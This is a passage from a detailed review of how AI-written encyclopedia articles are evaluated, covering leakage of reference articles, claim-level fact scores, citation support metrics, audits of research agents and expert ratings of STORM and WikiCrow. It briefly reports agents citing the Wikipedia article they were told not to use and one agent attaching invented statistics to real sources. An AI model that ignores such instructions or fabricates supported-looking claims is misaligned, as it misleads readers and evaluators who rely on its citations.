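The rule catches complete copies, but it can also remove pages that copied nothing and miss partial copies. For example, the one-sentence section "The light closed in 1998 after the harbour board installed an automatic beacon" has 12 different words. A long page about another lighthouse could easily contain "the", "light", "closed", "in", "after", "installed" and "an", and would be removed with a score of 0.58. A page that copied a few sentences from each long section might stay under the limit, as might a close paraphrase.

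Earlier and later researchers did less to exclude copies of the human-written article. Sauper and Barzilay excluded Wikipedia itself but, as Liu and colleagues noted, did not claim to have removed copies on other sites. Shao and colleagues mention excluding only the topic's own Wikipedia article. Instructions alone do not keep research agents from using the human-written article, since some agents in the December 2025 test cited the one they were being compared with.

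Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues report how much higher their scores would have been without these precautions. The closest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately gave a program information from the reference article. On a scale of 100, Liu and colleagues' cheating extractor added 25 points of ROUGE-L, and Quaremba and colleagues' questions added 28 points of ROUGE-1. Accidental leakage would usually add less, but even a very small leak could produce or hide a lead as narrow as STORM's over outline RAG.

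### Articles in the training data

Blocking a web page doesn't help if the model learned the article in training. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia and seldom publish a full list of the training data. GPT-3 might have trained on the standard test articles, so Goyal and colleagues avoided the problem by running their human comparison on news from March to June 2022, but they didn't measure how large the problem was.

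Quaremba and colleagues' results suggest that a small model retains little of a typical article's wording. They used only articles from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, had very probably trained on them. Yet the English paragraphs it wrote from the titles alone got a BLEU score of 0.02. Larger models may retain much more, especially about famous subjects. A model may also retain what an article covers without its exact words, which would help it choose the same topics and headings.

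The usual remedy is to test only on recent subjects. This works against memorisation if the subject itself is newer than the model's training data, so a recently edited article on an old town doesn't qualify. FreshWiki's newest articles date from September 2023, so they were new to the models of that time but not to those of late 2026. Keeping a test current requires new articles for each generation of models, which means that results from different years come from different subjects.

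Recent articles also have drawbacks as references. Editors have had less time to correct and complete them, and a search may still find copies on the web soon after publication.

People may have written recent articles with the help of a language model, so a generated article could score well because it resembles another model's prose. Quaremba and colleagues chose old articles to be sure that humans wrote them, but guarding against memorisation requires recent ones. Filtering out machine-written text would resolve this conflict, but the detectors they tested weren't accurate enough. Detectors trained for the task were right 78% of the time on average, and the others 58%.

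Testing on recent subjects is therefore worthwhile, but only if the search tool also blocks Wikipedia and its copies. Researchers could also measure leakage directly by running the same system with and without the block, and by comparing its scores on similar subjects from before and after the model's training ended.

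## Checking each claim and its citation

Overlap scores barely change when an article gets a date or birthplace wrong. To find such errors, researchers split a generated article into separate claims and look for evidence for each one. They may search Wikipedia, the web or the page that the article cites, and this choice affects what the resulting score means.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured how much of the information in biographies by language models had support in Wikipedia. They did not mark whole sentences right or wrong, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method has four steps:

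1. A language model receives the request "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name of someone who has a Wikipedia article.
2. Another model splits each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and annotators revise the list.
3. Other annotators look up each fact in English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.
4. The biography's score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all its facts.

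A model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote. People it declined to write about don't count.

The invented sentence "Clara Voss (born 1850 in Elmstad) was a painter, the daughter of a farmer" contains four facts. Wikipedia supports three of them but lists her father as a miller, so the sentence scores 0.75. The version that leaves out her father scores 1. BLEU gave the higher score to the version with the error.

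The annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the pattern of errors is still of interest. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography. Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying each person's Wikipedia article. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones had a citation.

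*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates its three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The first mostly holds for biographies, where pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. But even a simple fact can be debatable. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, although someone else had invented the metal detector some fifty years before he patented it.

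Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. A program finds five passages in the person's Wikipedia article, and a language model uses them to decide whether each fact is true. The researchers report an error of less than 2%, but only when the best version of the program is chosen for each system. The version that was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT underestimated Perplexity's score by 9.9 points. Another version, with ChatGPT as the checker, was within a point for Perplexity but overestimated the other two by 5.1 and 6.8 points. Both versions ranked the three systems correctly, but somebody testing a new model would not know in advance which version's scores to trust.

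A checker can also get the total right while getting many individual verdicts wrong. Suppose an article has 100 claims, 60 of them supported. A checker that wrongly rejects 15 supported claims and wrongly accepts 15 unsupported ones still reports 60%. Similarly, the version with the most accurate totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was worse than the ChatGPT checker at spotting individual unsupported facts. Automatic FActScore is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to finding which sentences an editor should correct.

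### A target for coverage

A program can score higher on factual precision by writing less. Suppose one article makes 40 claims, 34 of them supported, and another makes 10, all supported. The short article scores 1.0 and the long one 0.85, although the long one contains more than three times as many supported facts.

The smallest versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both had a FActScore of about 40%. But Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's contained 46, so the average Alpaca biography had about seven supported facts and the average Vicuna biography had about 18. Min and colleagues recommended publishing the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

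In 2024 Wei and colleagues combined precision and coverage in a single measure, F1@K. They introduced it with SAFE, a program that checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. If an article makes *N* claims and *S* of them have support,

- precision = *S* ÷ *N*
- recall = *S* ÷ *K*, but never more than 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

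An article with no supported claims scores 0. For the two articles above, the result depends heavily on *K*:

| Article | Precision | Recall, *K* = 40 | F1, *K* = 40 | Recall, *K* = 10 | F1, *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 of 40 claims supported | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a target of 40, the long article scores much higher, but with a target of ten, the short one does. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set the target, *K*, to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they compared. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same measure but describes *K* as the median number of supported claims, which lowers the target whenever the models make mistakes. Under either definition, the target depends on the other systems in the test, so the same article can score differently when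 those systems change.

F1@K also doesn't measure whether the claims it counts are the ones a reader needs. Min and colleagues describe a generated biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Adding ten facts about her childhood would raise the biography's score without filling that gap. A checklist of essential points would reveal the omission, but somebody has to write one for each subject.

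### Which statements to check

SAFE uses FActScore's instructions to split a text into claims, rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and discards those it labels irrelevant. It then searches for evidence on the rest. Song and colleagues found that the splitting step produced trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and overlapping ones. From a passage about Longwood House, it extracted separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

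Trivial and overlapping claims distort the score. If six of an article's ten substantial claims have support, its precision is 0.6. If splitting the article into claims also produces ten trivial claims, all supported, precision rises to 0.8. Overlapping claims can lower the score, because a single mistake may count three or four times.

VeriScore, a program by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims it classes as verifiable. Each claim must "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. It reads up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name. FActScore's splitter left claims like "His notable film credits include The Game", which is useless as a search query without the person's name.

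VeriScore also extracts larger claims. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, while FActScore would split it into three, for the founder, the year and the place. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score zero under VeriScore and two-thirds under FActScore. Precision scores from the two are therefore not comparable, even for the same text.

Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters were told to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, and the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove such content. They left it out to save time and money, and argue that it also discards claims worth checking.

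VeriScore checks a claim by searching for it on Google and giving a language model the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. It doesn't open the pages, so it can miss evidence that the excerpts leave out. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster program based on VeriScore, which was chosen because it suits more kinds of text than the older measures.

### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

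FActScore and VeriScore check claims against evidence they retrieve themselves, not against an article's citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) defines two scores that researchers commonly use to measure citation support. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their cited pages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation counts as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. If a sentence's citations together don't fully support it, they all score 0 for precision.

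For example, the sentence "Corran Point lighthouse is a 24-metre brick tower that operated from 1871 to 1998" might cite a newspaper for the dates, a heritage register for the tower and a tourist page about the nearby beach. The newspaper and the register together support the whole sentence, so recall is 1. Removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported, but the tourist page isn't needed, so precision is 2/3.

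Other researchers use the names "recall" and "precision" for different calculations. *WIKIGENBENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts a sentence as supported only if a single citation supports all of it. Under its formula, the lighthouse sentence has a recall and precision of 0. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is more lenient on precision and accepts a citation that supports only some key points, even if the rest of the sentence has no source.

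When Shao and colleagues tested STORM, citation recall was 84.8% and citation precision 85.2%. About 15% of the sentences therefore lacked support, according to the small language model they used as a judge. One of the researchers then examined all the rejected sentences in ten articles. Some were in fact supported, and others had no citation or were fragments created by faulty sentence splitting. The real errors were of three kinds:

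- **Improper inference**, the most common, where the article connected facts that the source didn't connect.
- **Inaccurate paraphrase.** One article said that the Crimean Bridge was completed in June 2020, but the source says only that it opened to freight trains that month. Passenger trains had been using it since December 2019.
- **Irrelevant sources**, which had nothing to do with the sentence.

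The researcher didn't examine the sentences that the judge had accepted, so the check could reveal sentences that the judge had wrongly rejected, but not ones it had wrongly accepted.

Yu and colleagues measured citation recall again with a different judge and search setup. STORM scored 77% on FreshWiki's well-covered subjects and 68% on poorly documented ones, whose short articles needed expanding. Their own program scored 85% and 82%. Citation support was worse for both programs on the poorly documented subjects, but STORM's dropped much more.

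Zhang and colleagues' dataset, WikiGenBench, covers 1,320 recent events, with 309 in the test set. Their best system, GPT-3.5 writing section by section from a plan, had a citation recall of 53.6% and a precision of 52.5%. When the same model wrote the whole article at once from five passages, recall was 34%, and raising the number of passages to 20 didn't help. The model got its highest fluency rating, 4.6 out of 5, when it wrote without source documents, although readers could not have verified any of that text.

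The gap between 54% here and 85% for STORM doesn't measure how much better STORM was, because STORM used GPT-4 to write its articles and WikiGenBench's formula rejects any sentence that needs two sources.

### False, badly cited or unsupported

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Suppose an article on the Corran Point lighthouse makes three claims and cites the 1998 newspaper report for each:

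| Claim | Newspaper | Other sources | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light closed in 1989 | Gives 1998 | Also give 1998 | False |
| The tower is 24 metres high | Doesn't give the height | The heritage register gives 24 metres | True, but the cited page doesn't support it |
| The first keeper was a former whaler | Doesn't mention the keeper | A search finds nothing | Unsupported anywhere |

An editor should correct the first claim and give the second a better citation. The third may be true, since "anywhere" covers only the places the checker looked, and a source may exist elsewhere, perhaps in an archive that isn't online. Wikipedia's rules still require the claim's removal unless somebody finds a source.

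Many published scores combine these cases. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from language models against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and were inconclusive about the other 135. VeriScore counts the last two groups, 144 claims in total, as "unsupported". A reader who took that for an error rate would conclude that 45% of the claims were false.

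Contradictions are easier to find in a full article about the subject than in search excerpts. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity's output that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven, Wikipedia left out something it should have included if it were true, such as a well-known film in an actor's career. Five were opinions that the model had presented as facts, three were the annotators' mistakes, one was an irrelevant statement, and one was an error in Wikipedia.

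### Citation checks of research agents in 2026

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in research reports by agents running 14 different models. They asked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
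|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who only clicked on a few links would therefore greatly overestimate the quality of these reports. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 below Opus 4.5. The test did not include the strongest models of December 2026.

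Cited claims were supported less often as the agents did more research. For GPT-5.4, 79% of cited claims were supported with a limit of two tool calls (such as searches), 46% with a limit of ten, and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mixed up facts when they had too many sources. The scoring method may explain part of the decline. It tests each citation separately, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail twice, and an agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the agent meant it to cover them.

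Other tests produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tests used different systems and rules, so these figures can't show whether citation support improved or declined between 2025 and 2026.

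*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied where the errors come from in three open-source research agents. In each agent, several models search, take notes and pass them to a coordinating model that assembles the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers traced each faulty sentence back through the notes to the model that introduced the error, then checked whether that model's input supported the statement.

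About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, statements that the input didn't support. In the rest, the input supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the statement came from a note without a citation. Hallucinations made up about 11% of MS-Agent's errors, and some of its reports cited the agent's own notes instead of web pages. They made up 95% of the errors for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Low citation recall can therefore result from careless referencing or from fabrication, depending on the system.

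Some of the referencing errors may be easy to fix. Hirsch and colleagues instructed AI-Q's coordinating model not to use information without a citation, and recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for the gain.

The language models used as judges in these studies also make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences, and the automatic method gave the same label for 76% of them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports a test on legal texts. GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented sources, while weaker models found about half. No model could reliably detect wrong page numbers, largely because the numbering was often available only in subscription databases.

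### When every claim passes

An article can mislead even if all its claims are true. Suppose it reads, "The harbour board dismissed the keeper in 1997. The light failed twice the following winter." Each sentence may have a good source, but together they suggest that the dismissal caused the failures. Wikipedia editors found connections like this in STORM's articles. In 11 comparisons they clearly preferred the simpler system's article, and in more than half of these they also rated STORM's lower for verifiability. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit human-written text that deceives by implication.

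Checking larger claims solves part of the problem. If the article states that the light failed because the keeper had gone, FActScore may separate the two events and lose the word "because". VeriScore is supposed to keep them together and reject the claim if no source supports the connection. But neither program would detect a connection that the article only implies by putting two sentences side by side. To find those, somebody has to read the whole passage and consider what it would lead a reader to believe.

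Programs can also merge two people with the same name. If a biography combines the careers of two men called Carlos Alfonso, a web search may find support for every claim, but on pages about different men. FActScore's automatic version reduces this risk by taking evidence only from the subject's own Wikipedia article, so it misses facts recorded elsewhere. For example, Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in the one on Arbore, and even the human annotators wrongly marked it as unsupported. A web-based checker could instead confirm that each page describes the same person, perhaps by comparing birth dates and occupations.

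None of these scores measures whether a source deserves trust. Min and colleagues argue that support is always relative to a source the user has chosen to trust, so the choice has to be explicit. But even a trusted source can be wrong. Wikipedia's text credited the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for his first film as a director, while a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one. The sentence in the text cited a news article that didn't support it, and Perplexity repeated the mistake.

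Wikipedia's rules forbid citing Wikipedia itself, but such citations can also pass these checks. A test could count them as unsupported. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, the agents from Grok and Doubao never cited the Wikipedia article used for comparison, and OpenAI's agent cited it for under 1% of its statements.

Finally, checking facts against Wikipedia works poorly for an article that is meant to add to it. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's facts about obscure people that Wikipedia didn't support and searched the rest of the web. They found evidence for three, including a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia article didn't mention. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. It would probably be higher for a program that searched for sources, since ChatGPT wrote from memory. The automatic FActScore would have no page to take evidence from if the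 subject had no Wikipedia article. Min and colleagues suggest replacing Wikipedia with a collection of news reports for recent events, or with research papers for scientific subjects.

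## Ratings by readers, experts and Wikipedia editors

Automatic checks of wording and citations can't establish whether an article is readable, balanced and fit for an encyclopedia. People have to judge that, and researchers have seldom asked those best placed to do so. Of the 51 studies that Reeves and Simperl reviewed, 44 used automatic measures, 10 used human raters from outside Wikipedia, 4 used experienced Wikipedia editors, and 7 put generated text on Wikipedia and followed what happened to it. Some studies used several of these methods. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, compared their suggested section headings with those in real articles and also showed them to crowd workers and editors.

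Reeves and Simperl searched the abstracts in five databases and got 4,909 results, more than half of them duplicates. They kept peer-reviewed studies from 2014 onwards in which researchers had built and tested a way of generating Wikipedia content. That content could be a link or a category, so some studies produced little prose to rate. Even the four studies involving editors dealt with small parts of an article. Editors judged headings in the study by Piccardi and colleagues, and the other three studies, by Kaffee and colleagues, were about opening sentences.

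### What each kind of rater can judge

Suppose an article says that the "beloved" Corran Point lighthouse closed in 1989, and cites a travel blog. A general reader finds the sentence clear. A lighthouse historian knows it closed in 1998. A Wikipedia editor objects to the word "beloved" and to the blog as a source, but won't notice the wrong year without checking it.

General readers are the easiest to recruit, and researchers mostly ask them about the writing. For example, Liu and colleagues asked about grammar and structure but not accuracy. Yang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to compare articles by WikiAutoGen, STORM and OmniThink on 100 topics. For each topic, three people chose which article was easiest to understand, which was most engaging, which was most comprehensive and which they liked best overall. WikiAutoGen won on all four.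 But people who are new to a subject can't easily tell what a comprehensive article should contain. The questionnaire also opened with a question about whether pictures would help readers understand the topic, which drew attention to WikiAutoGen's main advantage.

Subject experts can spot errors and omissions, but they may not know Wikipedia's rules. An expert might accept a true statement without a source, or a sensible conclusion that no source has drawn. Pochampally and colleagues had people edit generated articles until they were suitable for Wikipedia, and measured how much editing this took. Reeves and Simperl found it unclear how these people judged suitability, but thought they had mainly considered style and language.

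Piccardi and colleagues had eleven experienced editors judge ten suggested headings for each of 88 articles, and 43 crowd workers do the same for 1,024 articles, at 10 cents each. The editors approved fewer of the top suggestions than the crowd workers did (89% against 96%), but more of the ten suggestions overall (81% against 72%). The researchers attributed the gap to the editors' stricter criteria, but that would explain only the result for the top suggestions. The editors may have recognised less obvious headings as legitimate, but the two groups also rated different numbers of articles, so the mix of subjects may have affected the results.

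Both groups rated the suggestions far more favorably than the automatic score did, which counted only about 60% of the top ones as correct. The score marked "Award" wrong if the article had "Awards", and marked useful sections wrong if the article lacked them.

### Wikipedia editors on STORM

Shao and colleagues recruited ten editors to rate full articles written by STORM and by outline RAG, the strongest of the simpler programs. Each editor had made at least 500 edits and had more than a year of experience, and three had more than 15 years. The researchers chose 20 topics at random from their test set and assigned each pair of articles to two editors, which gave 40 comparisons. The editors saw each article beside excerpts from its sources and rated five qualities from 1 to 7. For verifiability, they had to consider Wikipedia's ban on original research as well as the citations.

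In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. The last column, Krippendorff's alpha, measures how much the editors agreed.

| Quality | Outline RAG | STORM | *p* | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 0.077 | 0.35 |
| Organisation | 3.25 | 4.00 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 0.347 | 0.26 |
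| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.084 | 0.35 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 0.843 | 0.39 |

Only the gain in organisation is clearly larger than chance would produce. The researchers also reported that 10% more of STORM's articles had good coverage, counting any rating of 4 or higher as good. But in the editors' instructions, a 4 for coverage meant "acceptable breadth" and a 5 meant "good coverage".

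Alpha is calculated as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same article, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were paired at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An alpha of 0.22 means that two editors who rated the organisation of the same article disagreed 78% as much as they would have by chance. The quality with the clearest difference between the systems was therefore also the one on which editors agreed least. This doesn't invalidate the result, because averaging reduces random disagreement, but it makes the rating of any single article unreliable. Some editors also contradicted themselves. In three of the 14 cases where an editor preferred the simpler program's article, the preference didn't match the editor's own ratings.

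The written comments are more informative than the averages. The most common complaint, made 12 times by seven of the ten editors, was about emotional or biased language. One editor counted 17 uses of "significant" in the article on Lahaina. Eleven comments were about irrelevant material or false connections, such as a long digression about the band KISS in an article on an Australian football final. Six were about missing information, five about the arrangement of sections, and five about dates, such as "as of December 13" without a year.

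The editors then compared one of the STORM articles they had rated with Wikipedia's article on the same subject, knowing which was which. One thought the AI articles had more depth, but the editors generally found them less informative than Wikipedia's. All ten agreed that STORM could help them prepare to write, eight that it would help with an article on a new topic, and seven that it could be useful to the Wikipedia community.

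The last figure is weak evidence of what the community wants. Editors who volunteer for a study of AI writing may be unusually open to it, and English Wikipedia's editors have since barred AI-written text.

### Biologists on WikiCrow

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, reports a blind comparison between Wikipedia and WikiCrow, a system that writes articles about human genes from scientific papers. WikiCrow uses a research agent called PaperQA2, which searches for papers and splits them into passages. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance, and the agent can follow citations from useful papers to find others. The agent then writes from the best summaries. WikiCrow runs the agent four times, once each for the gene's structure,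 function, interactions and clinical significance, and has a language model add an overview. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

The researchers tested it as follows:

1. They chose 300 genes at random from the 3,639 that had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub.
2. They sampled 500 statements from those Wikipedia articles. The statements came from 240 genes, so they had WikiCrow write articles on the same 240.
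3. They paired each Wikipedia statement with a random WikiCrow statement about the same gene. A statement could contain several sentences.
4. They removed differences in formatting and replaced the references with random numbers, to hide where each statement came from.
5. Four expert researchers, hired for the purpose, each received a shuffled list of 200 statements. They recorded whether a statement had a citation and whether the cited literature supported it. One unsupported sentence was enough to fail the whole statement.

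The graders completed 375 evaluations. The percentages exclude statements they marked as not applicable, for example because they couldn't access the source.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 189 | 186 |
| Statements counted | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Supported, out of those with a citation | 86.1% | 71.2% |

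WikiCrow had about half as many unsupported statements as Wikipedia. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0075), but the samples were small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 percentage points.

Skarlinski and colleagues then sorted the unsupported statements themselves. They attributed 12 of WikiCrow's and 26 of Wikipedia's to faulty reasoning, which included anything that none of the cited sources supported. Another 10 of WikiCrow's and 16 of Wikipedia's were probably correct but had the wrong citation or one that was too broad, such as a link to a whole database. The remaining WikiCrow statement was trivial. If only faulty reasoning counts, the error rates are 7% for WikiCrow and 15% for Wikipedia, so careless referencing by Wikipedia's editors doesn't explain the whole gap.

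### Objections to the comparison

WikiCrow's articles were compared with fairly modest Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia articles averaged 890 words, against 1,219 for WikiCrow's, and the researchers left out stubs but did not otherwise select for quality. Many may have started as stubs mass-produced by Gene Wiki, a project that created them for about 9,000 human genes, according to Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases. The project's group on Wikipedia was inactive by 2024, according to Bayer's review, *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*. A random sample is right for measuring typical gene articles, but the result can't be extended to subjects that many editors look after.

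The test also left out the genes that most needed articles. Cox, Hammerling and colleagues (2023) had presented an earlier version of the system in *WikiCrow* as a way to cover the 15,616 genes that had only a stub or no article. Scientists have probably published less about many of these genes, and systems that write from retrieved sources tend to do worse when there are few sources.

Some of the grading rules may have favoured WikiCrow. A statement failed if its source was a database that readers had to query themselves, and Cox and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia's editors often cite large databases. Longer statements were also more likely to fail. If each sentence has a 10% chance of being unsupported, a one-sentence statement fails 10% of the time and a three-sentence statement 27% of the time. Cox and colleagues found that WikiCrow cited sources much more often than human editors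 did, so its text may have been split into shorter statements.

Under another rule, which was more lenient than Wikipedia's, graders could pass a statement that wasn't in the source if any biology undergraduate would know it as background. Bayer thought this made the result more remarkable, given language models' reputation for inventing facts. But the rule applied to both WikiCrow and Wikipedia, so it lowers both error rates and doesn't necessarily favour either. Bayer also found only 235 articles in WikiCrow's online list, some of which seemed to have no counterpart on English Wikipedia.

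A more basic limitation is that the graders judged whether the citations supported the statements, not whether the statements were true. In its *PaperQA2* announcement, FutureHouse nevertheless called WikiCrow's summaries "more accurate on average" than Wikipedia's articles.

No one rated whole articles either, so the test could not reveal omissions, repetition, contradictions between sections or too much emphasis on one laboratory's work. The study is therefore good evidence that in 2024 a specialised system could cite scientific papers more reliably than typical Wikipedia gene articles did, but it provides little evidence about which articles would serve readers better.

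### Blinding and later comparisons

Graders can sometimes tell who wrote a text even when the author's name is removed. In their 2023 test, Cox and colleagues found that WikiCrow's many references usually identified it as the author. The 2024 test used random reference numbers but didn't hide how many references a statement had, so graders may still have guessed the author correctly in some cases.

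They would have had more trouble guessing which texts were AI-written from the prose. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise AI-generated content, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI-written academic passages and 64% of the human ones, compared with 50% for guessing. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers alongside 15 human-written ones, after the researchers had removed the original fonts and layouts from the human papers. The researchers chose the human papers partly for their citation counts, so these papers set a much higher standard than a random gene article would.

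In 2025 the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched that October. It found that Grokipedia's articles often copied Wikipedia almost entirely, and that where they differed, Grokipedia's sourcing was worse and its text was prone to error. PolitiFact's investigation was journalistic and didn't use blind ratings, so its findings can't be compared with WikiCrow's percentages. They do show why the success of one system specialised in genes shouldn't be generalised to all AI-written encyclopedias.

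Even expert comparisons of two human-written encyclopedias have been disputed. According to McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?*, the journal *Nature* found in 2005 that Wikipedia came close to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in scientific accuracy. Britannica's editors rejected the findings, and *Nature* defended them.

### Agreement, cost and fluency

Two or more of WikiCrow's graders judged the same statement in 40 cases, and they agreed in 31 of them, or 77.5%. Skarlinski and colleagues considered this good. But most statements passed, so graders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 57% of the time. The usual correction for chance gives

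(0.775 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.48

which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is better than the STORM editors managed, probably because it is easier to agree on whether a paper supports a statement than on whether an article is well organised. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between the two encyclopedias, so they are an unlikely explanation for WikiCrow's lead. They do make the exact error rates less certain.

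More specific questions may help. The questionnaire in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) has experts rate how clearly an article states the claim it is checking, and describes what each score means. An article gets 1 if it never mentions the claim, and 4 if the claim is there but hard to find. Such descriptions leave raters less room to apply their own standards, but they are harder to write for balance or importance.

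Careful checking is expensive. FutureHouse paid its graders $10 per statement, or $20 if they graded more than 50 by a deadline. At those rates, checking an article with 40 statements would cost $400 to $800, roughly 90 to 180 times the cost of generating one with WikiCrow. Shao and colleagues paid each editor $50 for the whole study. If the editors shared the work equally, each read eight articles, some of which may have had dozens of citations. They can hardly have checked every source, so their verifiability ratings probably reflect a few spot checks and a general impression.

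General impressions are a problem because good writing can make a text seem more accurate than it is. The Marrakesh editor who missed the error in Kaffee and colleagues' fluent sentence may be an example, but this case doesn't show how much fluency raises accuracy ratings. Researchers could measure the effect by putting the same errors into a polished and a clumsy version of an article and having different people rate each.

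WikiCrow's graders were better protected against this effect than STORM's editors, because they saw short passages and had to compare each one with its source. But they couldn't tell what was missing from the article or whether its parts fitted together. A study could have subject experts check a random sample of statements against the sources and Wikipedia editors read the whole article for balance, tone and omissions.

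## What happened when generated articles were published

Some researchers tested their programs by adding the output to Wikipedia and watching what editors did with it. They measured retention, which is whether the text remained after editors could have removed it. Retention reflects the judgement of people who apply Wikipedia's rules every day, but only if they read the text.

### Fifteen articles about diseases

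In 2008 Sauper and Barzilay began posting articles that their program had assembled from web passages. They chose diseases that had only a stub on English Wikipedia but enough information elsewhere online, and they cited the pages the passages came from. They reported on 15 articles that had been up for 5 to 11 months.

Editors had changed all 15 but had removed none for poor quality, and they had promoted ten from stubs to regular articles. The researchers sorted the edits by type:

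| Type of edit | Number |
|---|---|
| Links to other Wikipedia articles | 36 |
| Formatting | 25 |
| Grammar | 20 |
| Minor change of content | 2 |
| Major change of content | 1 |

In three cases editors deleted irrelevant material, including one whole section. The other 81 edits are weak evidence that anyone checked the facts, because a person can add a link or correct a verb without opening a source. The promotions are better evidence because someone had to decide that the article was no longer a stub, though they might have decided this mainly because it had become longer.

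Fifteen articles are also too few to rule out a substantial removal rate. If editors remove a share *p* of such articles, the chance that all 15 survive is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. If *p* is 18%, that chance is about 5%, so the removal rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

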